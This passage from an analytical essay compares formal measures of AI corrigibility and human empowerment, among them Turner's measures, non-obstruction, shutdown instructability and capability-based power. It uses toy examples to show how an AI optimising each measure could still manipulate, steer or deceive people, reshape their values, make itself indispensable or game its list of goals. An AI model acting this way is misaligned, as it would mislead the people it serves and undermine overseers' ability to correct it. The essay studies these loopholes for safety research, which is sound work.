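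Readers of Cannell's essay offered smaller examples, such as tourists who go down in a deep-sea submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. These people deliberately give up options because they want to commit to something. Cannell replied that many such cases exchange one kind of power for another. The submarine trip, for example, makes a good story to tell friends. He also thought the spacecraft hovered because the game was very short. If the craft had limited fuel and its pilot could live for years after landing, landing would be the empowering choice. That seems right, but it makes the assistant's behaviour depend heavily on how far ahead it looks. One reader pointed out that an assistant that looks too far ahead might never let anyone spend their money.

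Another response is to change what counts as power. A person who can never use their power arguably has none. An assistant could be scored on how well the person would achieve a goal drawn from a wide range of possible goals. An assistant that never let people use their resources would then score badly. But it is hard to say how people would act, or what the world would look like, if they valued paperclips instead of love. On the other hand, treating someone as an agent already involves imagining them pursuing other goals, so perhaps these hypotheticals are no stranger than most.

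### Counting only what a person could think of

Capacity also includes actions that people could never work out how to take. Cannell points out that some fairly short string of characters, typed into a computer today, would give almost anyone control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Nobody can feasibly compute that string, but by a naive calculation the cryptocurrency is as accessible to people as the money in their bank accounts.

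The same problem arises if an AI gives someone a control panel for the universe with 1,024 buttons, each with a different result. The person's empowerment is 10 bits, far more than in the corridor. But 1,000 of the buttons only produce different quantities of paperclips, and the person isn't clever enough to tell which are the other 24. (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result, in which capacity favours a board of switches that serve none of a person's goals.) A natural reply is that any sensible model of an agent has to account for its limited intelligence.

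Cannell's remedy is along these lines. He would count only the states a person is likely to be able to reach, given that a real and limited mind has to choose the actions. One way to make this precise is to let K be the set of actions, or longer plans, that the person could actually think of, and to take the maximum only over distributions that stay within K:

C_K = max over p(a) on K of I(A; S')

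If the person with the panel could identify only 8 of the buttons, their score would fall from 10 bits to 3. Counting only the options a person can identify also improves the assistant's incentives. Someone who has heard of only three of the four doors in the corridor has a score of log2 3, or about 1.58 bits, and telling them about the fourth raises it to 2. An assistant that kept someone so ignorant or frightened that they could think only of the first door would reduce their score to zero.

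However, a person talked into taking the first door can still think of the other three, so K still contains all four actions. Because C_K is a maximum over p(a), it does not depend on the person's habits, and it is 2 bits whether they take the first door on 25% of visits or on 97%. The original argument therefore still applies to any influence that leaves K unchanged.

A harder case is an AI that changes someone's mind so that they value only power. They could give their power away, but they never do. If the change made giving it away unthinkable, K would shrink and the score would fall, but K would stay the same if they could still imagine doing so and just didn't want to. The assistant might even gain from making the change, because a person who values only power will tend to move through states with many options. One reply is that many concepts become fragile once a superintelligent AI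 is involved, and that empowerment may hold up longer than corrigibility. That may be so, but the corridor example doesn't require superintelligence, only an assistant that is good at persuading someone to choose a room.

The boundary of K is also hard to draw. If K includes every action a person could conceivably think of, it includes almost everything. A stricter rule might include only actions the person would take with at least some minimum probability. Actual behaviour would then affect the score only when an action's probability crossed that minimum. If the minimum were 2%, the sales talk in the corridor would cut the score from 2 bits to zero. If it were 1%, the assistant could raise the probability of choosing the first door to 97%, leave each of the others at exactly 1%, and keep the full 2 bits.

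## If corrigibility is measured as a capacity, does manipulation lower the score?

The channels so far have run from a person's actions to the state of the world. Channel capacity can also measure how much a person can change the AI itself, which is closer to the usual meaning of corrigibility. In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (Turner, 2021), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner informally describes a corrigible AI as one that lets people modify its policy and does not manipulate them. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. His formal measure is the maximum mutual information between the human's policy now and the AI's policy later:

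Corrigibility = max over p(π_H) of I(π_H at time t; π_AI at time n | s_t, π_AI at time t)

Here π_H is the human's policy, π_AI is the AI's policy, t is the present and n is a later time. The calculation holds the current state s_t and the AI's current policy fixed. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(π_H) on the policies the human can think of, much as C_K included only actions a person could think of.

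The environment, not the human or the AI, determines how actions change policies. For example, it might include a terminal where the human can type in a new policy for the AI. If the human can reliably install any one of four policies, the score is 2 bits. If the terminal accepts only one yes-or-no change per turn, the score is at most 1 bit after one turn and 3 bits after three. The score is zero if the AI disables the human before any change goes through.

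Suppose a robot copies the human, jumping left when the human jumps left and right when the human jumps right. The human's action determines the robot's, so a capacity measured over actions would be 1 bit. If the human can only choose which way to jump, policy-modification corrigibility is zero, because the robot's policy is to copy the human either way.

### The red and blue room

Turner's example is a room with blue walls. The human can attempt to make the walls red or blue, make a determined effort to do so, or type a new policy into the AI's terminal. The AI can do nothing, switch the terminal off, or push for a colour by persuasion, force or manipulation. Persuasion defeats an attempt at the other colour but not a determined effort. Force always produces the AI's colour. Manipulation produces it with a probability x that the AI chooses, whatever the human does, and the AI also disregards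 attempts to change its policy when it manipulates.

A simplified version shows what manipulation does to the score. Suppose the AI's policy is to paint the walls red, and the human can either leave it alone or type in a policy of painting them blue. If the terminal works, the human's choice is worth 1 bit. If the AI manipulates with x = 50%, a human who leaves the policy alone still gets red every time, but one who types in the blue policy gets red half the time and blue half the time. Information theorists call a channel with one reliable and one unreliable input a Z-channel. If the human tries for blue with probability q, the mutual information is

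I = h(q(1 − x)) − q h(x)

where h(y) = −y log2 y − (1 − y) log2(1 − y) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability y. Choosing the best q gives the capacity:

C = log2(1 + (1 − x) x^(x/(1 − x)))

At x = 0.5 this is log2 1.25, or about 0.32 bits. The best q is 0.4, so the AI ends up with the blue policy 20% of the time, and the mutual information is h(0.2) − 0.4 × 1 = 0.72 − 0.4 = 0.32. The score would be 0.76 bits if the manipulation worked 10% of the time, 0.05 bits if it worked 90% of the time, and zero, the same as with force, if it always worked.

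Persuasion does not lower the AI's score. Turner reasons that the human presumably has policies that ignore persuasion "if they put their mind to it", and the score is a maximum over a set of policies that includes those. As with the sales talk in the corridor, the score would be the same even if no human ever ignored the persuasion.

So the score falls only because the rules of the room define manipulation as a kind of override. Turner acknowledges that he built this into the example, and that a real AI would exploit how people make decisions, through biased information or emotional pressure. Unless those methods make some policies unthinkable, the measure does not distinguish them from persuasion.

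One reader objected that a modeller who writes manipulation into the rules must first define it, and "anything that you forget to define as manipulation is fully up for grabs". Soares and colleagues had a similar worry about penalties for deception. Turner replied that he was proposing a way to measure corrigibility, not a solution.

### The shoe test

Turner also has an informal test for telling persuasion from manipulation. Suppose people ask an AI to help them buy shoes. If the AI persuades them honestly, which for Turner means giving them true and unfiltered information, those who like red buy red shoes and those who like blue buy blue ones. If it manipulates them, everyone buys red shoes, whatever color they like.

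If half the shoppers like each colour, the purchase gives 1 bit of information about a shopper's taste in the honest case and none in the manipulated one. Turner's score has no variable for what the human likes, so it misses choice steering that the shoe test detects.

Everyone might also buy red shoes without being manipulated, because the blue ones fall apart in the rain. Turner answers that manipulation, unlike honest persuasion, makes a wide range of goals harder to achieve. A warning about the blue shoes would help most shoppers get what they want only if it were true. The test works less well when an AI changes what people value. If an AI spends months giving someone a taste for red, the red shoes they buy still match their taste on the day they buy them.

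### Corrections that never take effect

Turner worried about an AI that steers people into correcting only what it would do in situations that will never arise. Suppose the AI's policy consists of ten yes-or-no decisions, eight of them about events that won't happen, and the terminal allows at most eight changes. The AI could steer people into changing only those eight decisions and score 8 bits, the most the terminal allows, without ever behaving differently.

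Turner thinks the problem disappears if the human can type in any policy. The maximum would then be 10 bits, and confining people to the eight irrelevant decisions would lower the AI's score by 2 bits. But the score drops only if the AI can divert every policy the human might adopt. If the AI only recommends the irrelevant changes, the human could ignore it, so the score stays at 10 bits even if everyone follows the recommendation.

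A high score doesn't mean that the AI does what people ask, either. It might go right when told to go left, and left when told to go right. The human's choice still determines the AI's policy exactly, so no information is lost. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly note that relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged, but a decoder that tries to recover the human's goal then never succeeds. The score also doesn't account for any harm that a correction does to the human. Turner's extreme example is an AI that kills the human just before adopting the policy they asked for.

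In *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, tailcalled argued that an AI trying to raise its score would seek out such cases. A correction with real effects might stop the AI from finding more ways for people to correct it, so it would do better to start with irrelevant ones. It could also make corrections depend on something nobody would do, such as first entering a torture chamber. Or it could lock someone in a box with a computer that gives complete control over the AI to anyone who enters the right password. Typing the password is easy, so whether this counts as control depends on which policies the human can "think of". The same problem arose for empowerment, with the string of characters that unlocks a fortune in cryptocurrency.

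Another reader pointed out that the measure counts policies regardless of whether they are good. If there were 10^30 good policies and 10^50 bad ones, an AI that let people install any of the good ones but none of the bad would score about 100 bits, while one that let them install only the bad ones would score about 166. The reader suggested giving more weight to changes that people might want, though this requires some idea of what people want. The reader also suggested replacing the fixed list of thinkable policies with a measure of how hard each policy is to find and adopt, which could account for an AI that makes a policy harder, but not impossible, to think of.

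Turner himself called the measure "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against".

### Non-obstruction

The reader who counted good and bad policies preferred an earlier idea of Turner's. In 2020 he had proposed non-obstruction, a condition that refers to goals but doesn't require anyone to know which goal a person has:

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in S

S is a set of goals that the human might have. For a goal P in S, V_P(on) is how well the human would achieve P, on average, with the AI switched on, and V_P(off) is how well they would achieve it with the AI off. Both depend on pol(P), which describes how this particular human would act in pursuit of P, including their mistakes and, if they are easily persuaded, the effect of persuasion.

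Turner illustrates this with a small game. If the human leaves the AI off, they can choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, it always chooses pancakes for them. That suits someone who likes pancakes best but obstructs anyone who would rather have donuts or a dog. An AI that doesn't know the human's goal can avoid this by leaving enough of the decision to the human, who knows it.

The condition can detect choice steering in the corridor. Suppose the doors are unmarked, and a person who wants a particular room finds it 70% of the time without help. The table gives the person's chance of reaching the room they want.

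| Room the person wants | No assistant | Honest directions | Sales talk for the first room | Slight bias towards the first room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 70% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Any other | 70% | 95% | 1% | 71% |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The sales talk fails the condition for three of the four goals. The condition has to hold for every goal, so the gain for people who want the first room doesn't make up for this. Unlike empowerment, the condition depends on what the person would actually do, which pol(P) describes. The assistant that talked the student out of the family bakery would also fail, since she would have had a better chance of becoming a baker without it.

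The last column shows a weakness. This assistant deprives people who want one of the other rooms of almost all the benefit of honest directions, but it passes because they still do slightly better than they would alone. The more useful an assistant is, the more it can steer people without leaving anyone worse off than they would be without it. It can also steer them between outcomes that no goal in S distinguishes. If two rooms are equally quiet and S contains only "somewhere quiet to read", it can pick one, send every reader there, and still pass.

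S can't contain every goal, because any AI obstructs the goal of never switching on an AI. Someone therefore has to decide which goals deserve protection.

### How value shaping can escape

Non-obstruction considers one goal at a time, and it is unclear how to apply it to someone whose goal changes, such as the person whom the assistant gradually turned from a reader into a card player. If pol(reading) describes someone who wants to read throughout, that person can still use the quiet room. Someone who wants to play cards can still use the card table. The assistant obstructs neither goal, even if few people still want to read because of its influence.

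Alternatively, pol(reading) could describe someone who starts out wanting to read and then responds to the assistant as a real person would. That person ends up playing cards and does badly at the original goal, so the assistant fails the condition. But a doctor who persuaded a smoker to stop wanting cigarettes would also fail it, if smoking were in S. Turner's explanation fixes a goal and then follows the human's plan for it, which seems closer to the interpretation that allows value shaping.

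Carey and Everitt made non-obstruction precise for an AI that a human can ask to shut down. They allow the human's values and behaviour to change, and require that after each change the human does at least as well as if the AI shut down. An obedient AI always shuts down on request, and a vigilant human requests a shutdown whenever their information implies that they would be better off with one. Carey and Everitt proved that an AI meets the requirement, for all changes that don't make the human less vigilant, exactly when it is obedient and ensures that the human is vigilant.

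In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user's requests and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It still shuts down when it should, because it has worked out what the user wants. But if the user had simply wanted it to obey, its behaviour would be worth −1, compared with 0 for shutting down, so the chatbot is obstructive. An AI that deceived people into leaving it on when they should turn it off would also fail, because those people would no longer be vigilant.

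Carey and Everitt say that even a stricter condition they define, shutdown instructability, lets an AI influence people's moods, preferences and instructions about matters other than shutdown, provided it does enough good to compensate. For example, an AI that cures cancer could also manipulate people into giving it more computing power and still meet the condition.

An AI can also pass the non-obstruction condition by making itself indispensable, because this version compares letting the AI continue with shutting it down only once it has acted. Suppose people were at 0 before the AI arrived, and its actions have put them at −5 while it runs and −10 if it stops. A vigilant human would leave it running. Shutdown instructability rules this out by also requiring caution, meaning that people must be able to expect at least 0 if the AI shuts down.

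Vigilance is also hard to check without knowing what people want, since its definition includes the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt point out that someone who had that function could just build an AI to maximise it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that its design is corrigible and beneficial if people meet some mild assumptions about vigilance. However, an AI that made people less watchful could undermine those assumptions.

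### Compared with what?

Several replies to Turner's 2020 proposal questioned the comparison with leaving the AI off. One reader imagined a person who doesn't yet know whether they want P or Q. The person's current plan is ideal for Q but only 40% as good as possible for P. The AI knows of another plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. Telling the person about it would probably lower their result for Q by 1%, so strict non-obstruction would forbid the AI from doing so, even though almost anyone in that position would want the information.

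Turner suggested allowing a small margin, for instance by requiring the AI to preserve at least 98% of what people could achieve without it. The reader agreed that this would deal with the likely cases. But if 35 successive systems each took away 2% of what was left, people could achieve only about half of what they once could. Turner discussed a similar case, in which a series of systems each push people slightly towards clicking on advertisements. He proposed comparing the result with the world before any of these systems existed, such as the world of the early 21st century.

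People who don't switch on one AI may switch on a similar one instead. If the person in the corridor would otherwise have used a rival assistant with the same sales talk, the sales talk doesn't count as obstruction under this comparison. Turner answered that the comparison needs some common sense and should look at what people could achieve by their own efforts over, say, a month.

Much also depends on pol, the function that describes how people would act given their goals. If an AI overestimated how well people pursue their goals, it could put them in situations that only a very capable person would handle well. For example, it might disclose a serious risk on page 60 of a document and assume that everyone reads that far. Turner replied that he had meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why people want corrigibility, not as a rule for an AI to optimise. He compared it to Kepler's laws,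 which describe how planets move but are not a plan for reaching the Moon. Using non-obstruction as a rule would require a model of how people would act if they had goals they don't have.

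## Does it help to measure actual behaviour or attainable goals?

Empowerment measures the best use a person could make of their options, so it doesn't fall when an assistant talks them into a worse use of them. Three other measures depend on what people would actually do. Realised information is how much information a person's actual behaviour, rather than the best possible behaviour, carries to outcomes. Goal revelation is how much an observer learns from the outcome about which goal the person pursued. Capability-based power combines the probabilities that the person would attain each of many possible goals if they pursued it.

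Steering changes behaviour, so it can change all three scores. It doesn't always lower them, though, and sometimes it raises them.

### Information in actual choices

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a form of realised information called effective empowerment. It relates what a person does now to the state of the world some steps later, and gives nearer steps more weight:

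effective empowerment = expected value of Σ_t γ^t I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Here a_t is the person's action at step t, s_t is the state at that step, s⁺ is the later state, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how far into the future the measure extends. The action probabilities come from how the person and the assistant actually behave. Dropping the maximum was mainly a practical choice, because researchers can record what people do but not what an ideal signaller would do in their place.

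The sales talk in the corridor lowers this measure from 2 bits to 0.24, but an honest warning about a fire in the other three rooms would lower it just as much.

The figure also depends on what people want in the first place. If all visitors open the right door for the room they want, and nobody influences them, realised information is simply the uncertainty about their goals:

| Share of visitors who want each of the four rooms | Realised information |
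|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2 bits |
| 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 1.75 bits |
| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.85 bits |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 bits |

An assistant that maximises this score therefore has a reason to interfere when most visitors want the same room. In the third case, it could raise the score from 0.85 to 2 bits by persuading 60 of every 100 visitors to give up the first room, which they wanted, and spreading them evenly over the other three.

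The paper proves a theorem that seems to rule this out. If J is the average reward people obtain and β is how strongly they favour better actions over worse ones, then for a sufficiently long horizon

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × J

where e is the constant 2.718. A high score would then guarantee a certain average reward. But the proof assumes that people's goals spread evenly over the possible ones, that people can eventually reach every state, and that they choose actions according to the reward these really bring. Lopsided tastes violate the first assumption. So does deception violate the last, since a deceived visitor opens a door for the sake of something that isn't behind it.

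In simulations, the method helps well. The paper tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game for two, with a simulated cook trained to imitate human play. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 when the assistant used this method, 69 when it moved at random, 39 when it inferred the cook's reward, and 5 when it used the earlier method of Du and colleagues. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant passed over a nearly full pot and helped fill the empty one the cook had started on, because that gave the cook's own actions more effect. The assistant couldn't talk to the cook or change which dish the cook preferred.

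*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies an empowerment objective to language models, using only text that people had written. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred the resulting assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time, and its acceptance rate was 31% higher. These results are encouraging evidence that the assistant is useful, but acceptance would also rise if an assistant became better at persuading people.

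### What an outcome reveals about a goal

In Turner's shoe test, the colour of the shoes gives away the shopper's taste unless someone has manipulated the shopper. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a quantity that makes this precise:

Rev(s) = I(G; ξ | s) = H(G | s) − H(G | ξ, s)

G is the person's goal, ξ is the sequence of states that follows from the state s, and H is uncertainty in bits. An observer starts with a probability for each of N possible goals, usually 1/N, and revises those probabilities after watching what happens. Goal revelation is the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty, so it can't exceed log2 N bits.

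If four goals are equally likely and visitors always find the right room, the room a visitor ends up in provides 2 bits of information about their goal. If the doors are unmarked, and visitors find the right room 70% of the time and otherwise end up in any of the other three equally often, it provides 0.64 bits. If visitors choose a door by rolling a four-sided die, it provides zero bits, because the choice doesn't depend on what they wanted. Their realised information is still 2 bits, because the door determines the room.

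Revelation can fall because different goals lead to the same behaviour or because different behaviours lead to the same outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the observer's remaining uncertainty splits exactly into these two parts. In the corridor, this separates steering from override. With steering, everyone opens the first door whatever they want, and all 2 bits of lost revelation come from identical behaviour. With override, visitors turn different handles but motors always open the first door, so all 2 bits come from identical outcomes.

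That diagnosis would be useful, but it is fragile. Under the split, two goals count as leading to the same behaviour only if every action has exactly the same probability under both. If people who want the third room resist the sales talk very slightly more often than the rest, almost all of their lost revelation moves from the first part to the second.

### Adding up attainable goals

Neither realised information nor goal revelation depends on whether people get what they want. Capability-based power does. Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as a set of states in which the person would have what they want, such as all the states in which they are in the third room. The capability C(s, g) of attaining goal g from state s follows a recursion:

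- C(s, g) = 1 if s is already in g
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is not in g and nothing more can happen
- C(s, g) = γ_h × the expected value of C(s', g) otherwise

Here s' is the next state and γ_h is a discount factor slightly below 1. The expectation depends on how this person would act to achieve g, how other people behave, and what the AI does. Suppose someone who wants the third room has a 90% chance of finding the corridor and then an 80% chance of opening the right door. If γ_h is 0.99, their capability in the corridor is 0.99 × 0.8, or 0.792. Before they find the corridor, their capability is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.792, or about 0.71.

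A sum over all the goals on the list then gives the person's power:

I(s) = log2 Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliable control counts for more than a collection of gambles. With the value Heitzig and Potham favour, ζ = 2, two goals that a person can certainly attain give log2 2 = 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give log2(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. This form follows from axioms, including that the names of the goals must not matter, that adding an unattainable goal must change nothing, and that the scores of two unrelated situations must add up. The full objective also combines scores over time and across people, because an assistant that serves one person can take power from bystanders, and it gives extra weight to people with the lowest scores.

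To work out these capabilities, the AI needs a goal-conditioned policy. Like Turner's pol, this describes how the person would act for each possible goal, including their mistakes. Allowing for mistakes greatly changes what the AI would do. Suppose, using a standard model of imperfect choice, that a person picks the right item about 87% of the time from a list of 4, about 53% from a list of 19 and about 17% from a list of 100. Empowerment rises from 2 to 4.2 to 6.6 bits as the list grows. With ζ = 2, capability-based power is 1.6 bits for 4 items, 2.4 for 19 and 1.5 for 100, so the AI would offer about 19 items.

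Someone has to choose which 81 of the 100 books to leave out, even if a shorter list seems considerate. Any 19 books get the same score if people can pick them out equally well, because the score doesn't depend on which goals they are. An assistant with some other preference could therefore act on it by choosing which books to leave out.

An earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, includes a small test in which a locked door separated a simulated person from part of a grid. The robot's reward depended only on this kind of power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and step out of the way. Like the cook's assistant, the robot could help only by moving things.

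### From attainment to capacity

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that the measures form a chain:

B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ 𝔈(s)

Empowerment, 𝔈, is on the right, for a person who can react to events. Directed information, a form of realised information, is next to it. It counts how people's actions affect later states but not how states affect their later actions. Goal revelation comes next. B is a lower bound that increases with capability-based power.

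The inequality on the right holds because actual behaviour can't carry more information than the best possible behaviour. The middle one holds because a goal affects the world only through what the person does. Any gap between its two sides comes from actions that vary for reasons unrelated to the goal, such as the roll of a die.

For the inequality on the left, imagine an observer who guesses the goal by checking which one the outcome satisfies. This observer is right at least as often as people attain their goals. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain someone with a given error rate can be:

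B = log2 N − h(x) − x log2(N − 1)

Here x is the highest error rate consistent with the person's power, capped at the rate for blind guessing, and h(x) is the uncertainty about an event with probability x. In the unmarked corridor, visitors find the right room 70% of the time, so if ζ = 1 for simplicity, x is 0.3 and B is 2 − 0.88 − 0.48 = 0.64 bits. With honest directions and a 95% success rate, B is 1.63 bits. The proof assumes that all goals are equally likely, that no outcome satisfies two of them, and that none is already attained at the start.

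So if people can attain most of their goals, the other three quantities can't be small. The reverse isn't true, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give two counterexamples.

In the first example, a toggle board, a person has three steps in which to act and might want to enter any of four rooms. One robot blocks the rooms but gives the person a board with seven switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable histories and an empowerment of 9 bits. Another robot freezes the board and opens the rooms. The person can then enter one of the four rooms at step one, two or three, or wait throughout, which gives 13 histories and an empowerment of log2 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment would choose the board, even though the person can't attain any goal with it and goal revelation is zero. With the rooms open, the person can attain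 every goal, and revelation reaches its maximum of 2 bits.

The second example is an interface with its labels swapped. A person wants one of two things and gets it 90% of the time. Otherwise, the interface fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. An observer learns 1 bit when it works and nothing when it fails, so revelation is 0.9 bits. Suppose somebody then swaps the two outcomes and the person carries on as before. Revelation is still 0.9 bits, because the outcome identifies the goal just as well, but the person never gets what they want. The floor B falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

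A real person would probably notice the swap after a few tries and press the other button. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention earlier work on assistive interfaces that relied on a similar idea, that users give noisier commands when the controls make no sense. But someone who visits the corridor only once, or who can't tell a good outcome from a bad one until much later, can't adapt.

Even without useless switches or swapped labels, the measures often disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person could choose among eight actions that led to five possible outcomes, and every outcome was a possible goal. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of capacity, 0.497 bits of revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. Capacity and revelation ranked the same state highest in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%.

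### The four doors under each measure

The table below shows a constructed example. A quarter of visitors arrive wanting each room, every handle works, and the assistant's persuasion always succeeds. The calculation of capability-based power uses ζ = 2 and no discounting.

| What the assistant does | Visitors who get the room they now want | Empowerment | Realised information | Goal revelation | Capability-based power |
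|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Talks everyone into the first door | 25% | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Talks each visitor into the door next to the right one | 0% | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | −∞ |
| Persuades everyone to pick a door at random | 25% | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | −2 bits |
| Makes everyone want the first room, with goals counted as they now are | 100% | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
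| Makes everyone want the first room, with all four goals still counted equally | 100% | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

If the assistant talks everyone into taking the first door, the capability is 1 for the first room and 0 for the others, so the sum is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If each visitor takes a neighbouring door instead, all four capabilities are 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Heitzig and Potham avoid infinite scores by requiring that every state belong to some goal. If being in the corridor counts as a goal already attained, the score in the second case is 0 bits, compared with 2.32 bits when the assistant does nothing.

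Capability-based power is the only measure that falls in all three cases of choice steering, but it doesn't fall when the assistant changes what people want. Even if nobody wants the third room any more, someone who did would open the third door and get in, so that capability is still 1. The AI sums scores over every possible goal and has no belief about which one people actually have. It therefore doesn't need to guess what they want, but the sum also stays the same when a goal disappears.

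Realised information and goal revelation do change in the fifth row, but this doesn't help, because both are zero whenever everyone wants the same thing, whether or not an assistant caused this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues fix the observer's distribution of goals before the interaction begins, which corresponds to the last row, where value shaping has no effect. An observer could instead measure how much the room reveals about the goal each visitor arrived with. That would be 0 bits after the assistant's work, but also if the visitors had all changed their minds after a fair discussion.

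Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor on revelation that a company could estimate from records of how people use its system. Let P be the share of interactions in which people attain the goal they pursued. Let q be the chance that the outcome satisfies a goal picked at random from the list. Then

Rev ≥ P log2(P/q) + (1 − P) log2((1 − P)/(1 − q))

In the second row, P and q are both 25%, and the floor is zero. In the third row, P is 0% and the floor is 0.42 bits, so a company would also have to check that P is higher than q. The estimate requires knowing what each person wanted. If the assistant had already changed someone's wishes, that person would report the new ones and count as a success. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the floor only for monitoring, because a system trained to raise it would corrupt the measurement.

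### Steering that capability-based power still permits

The drop in the second and third rows depends on how the AI models people. Heitzig and Potham let a person's behaviour depend on what the AI has already done, so a good model could include the effect of a sales talk. But the model in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* is much simpler. The simulated person knows what every action leads to, may be wrong about what other people will do, and expects the AI to take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. They say this last assumption isn't realistic and serves to give the AI a reason to make promises. The model can also include habits and a level of rationality that varies with the situation, which a designer could use to represent persuasion. If nobody does, the simulated person still opens the right door after the sales talk, and the score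 stays at 2 bits.

A second weakness is that the score can rise when an assistant makes one goal easier to attain at the expense of others, because the exponent ζ is above 1. In the unmarked corridor, where visitors find any room 70% of the time, the score is log2(4 × 0.7²) = 0.97 bits. Suppose an assistant nudges people towards the first door, so that those who want the first room always find it and those who want another find it 60% of the time. The capabilities still add up to 2.8, but the score rises to log2(1 + 3 × 0.6²) = 1.06 bits. Turner's non-obstruction condition would forbid this, because three of the four groups do worse than they would alone. Honest directions with a 95% success rate would give 1.85 bits, so the problem arises only when the assistant can't help everyone that well.

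The incentive to hoard options also remains. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of having a child, which leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday. Capability-based power differs from empowerment here because becoming a parent can itself be one of the goals, but Heitzig and Potham's objective also scores later states and strongly penalises those in which a person can attain little.

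For one person and the simplest parameters, the objective amounts to a penalty at each moment of 1 divided by the effective number of attainable goals. The student choosing between a general degree and the family bakery can attain any of nine careers when she makes her choice, so the penalty is 1/9. The degree would leave eight careers open and the bakery one. The AI treats the nine goals as equally likely, so it expects her to take the degree with probability 8/9. The expected penalty at the next step is (8/9 × 1/8) + (1/9 × 1) = 2/9, and the total over both steps is 1/3.

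Suppose the assistant can put her off the bakery so thoroughly that she would take the degree even if she wanted to be a baker. Baking is no longer an attainable goal, so the first penalty rises to 1/8. But the second falls to 1/8, because she is certain to take the degree, and the total is only 1/4. The assistant would gain by steering her as long as it gave the second step more than a seventh of the weight of the first. Capability-based power does reflect the loss of the bakery, but in the objective the fall in the second penalty outweighs that loss.

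### False beliefs about other people

Heitzig and Potham expect one kind of manipulation from their AI, which might give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour when accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to attain. They have in mind situations in which people who correctly predict each other all end up with a poor result.

Suppose snow has blocked a road that two neighbours share. Either could clear it alone, but each would rather leave the work to the other. If they have accurate expectations of each other, each goes out half the time, so the road is open 75% of the time. Once it is open, each neighbour can drive to any of four places. Now suppose an assistant falsely tells each of them that the other is ill. Both go out, so the road is always open. The lie raises the assistant's score because, with ζ = 2 and no discounting, each person's power rises from log2(4 × 0.75²)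 = 1.17 bits to 2 bits.

Heitzig and Potham suggest subtracting a penalty for the divergence between what people believe about others and what the AI expects those others to do. Suppose each neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will go out, when both certainly will. Each belief then has a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, of log2 10 = 3.3 bits from the truth. The AI gains 0.83 bits per person from the lie, so a penalty of more than 0.25 for each bit of divergence would outweigh this gain. The penalty would also give the AI a reason to tell people what it knows about each other's likely behaviour.

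The penalty covers only beliefs about other people, though, so it wouldn't apply to a false claim about a room or about the AI itself. A larger gain could also outweigh it, and the AI would need a good estimate of what people believe. Heitzig and Potham warn more generally that a system might learn a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour, which they call "wishful thinking". An AI that wrongly expected its listeners to see through a lie would predict little or no penalty for telling it.

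They also doubt that these effects, which occur only when they increase people's total power, are always undesirable. The neighbours might agree that a cleared road was worth a white lie. But corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues defined it, includes not deceiving the people in charge, with no exception for lies that benefit them. People who can't rely on what an AI says about others are also less able to judge whether to correct it.

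### Who writes the list of goals?

Capability-based power is a sum over a list of goals, so it depends on how someone divides the world into goals. Heitzig and Potham note that some goals may come in many more variations than others, which allows both mistakes and manipulation. Suppose the first room is a small theatre with 29 seats, and the list counts each seat as a goal but each of the other three rooms as only one. A visitor who can attain all 32 goals has 5 bits. Persuading everyone to go to the theatre, where they can still choose a seat, removes three goals and leaves each visitor with log2 29 = 4.86 bits. If the list had one goal per room, the same persuasion would have reduced each visitor's power from 2 bits to 0.

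An AI that had any influence over the list could therefore make the kind of steering it prefers carry little penalty. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues announced a companion manuscript on how a robot that maximises capability can game its own list of goals, and on a design change to prevent this. The manuscript doesn't appear to have come out by early December 2026.

Heitzig and Potham suggest dropping the separate list of goals and counting every possible state, or every possible continuation from the present, as a goal. In its simplest form, this seems to bring back the toggle board problem. If each history of switch positions counts as a goal, someone who can carry out any of them has 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 goals within reach, including those that take fewer than three steps. That is about 9.2 bits without discounting. With the rooms open and the board frozen, the count is 28, or 4.8 bits, so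 the AI would again choose the board. To prevent this, someone has to decide that rooms matter and switch positions don't, which is a judgement, though a coarse one, about what people value.

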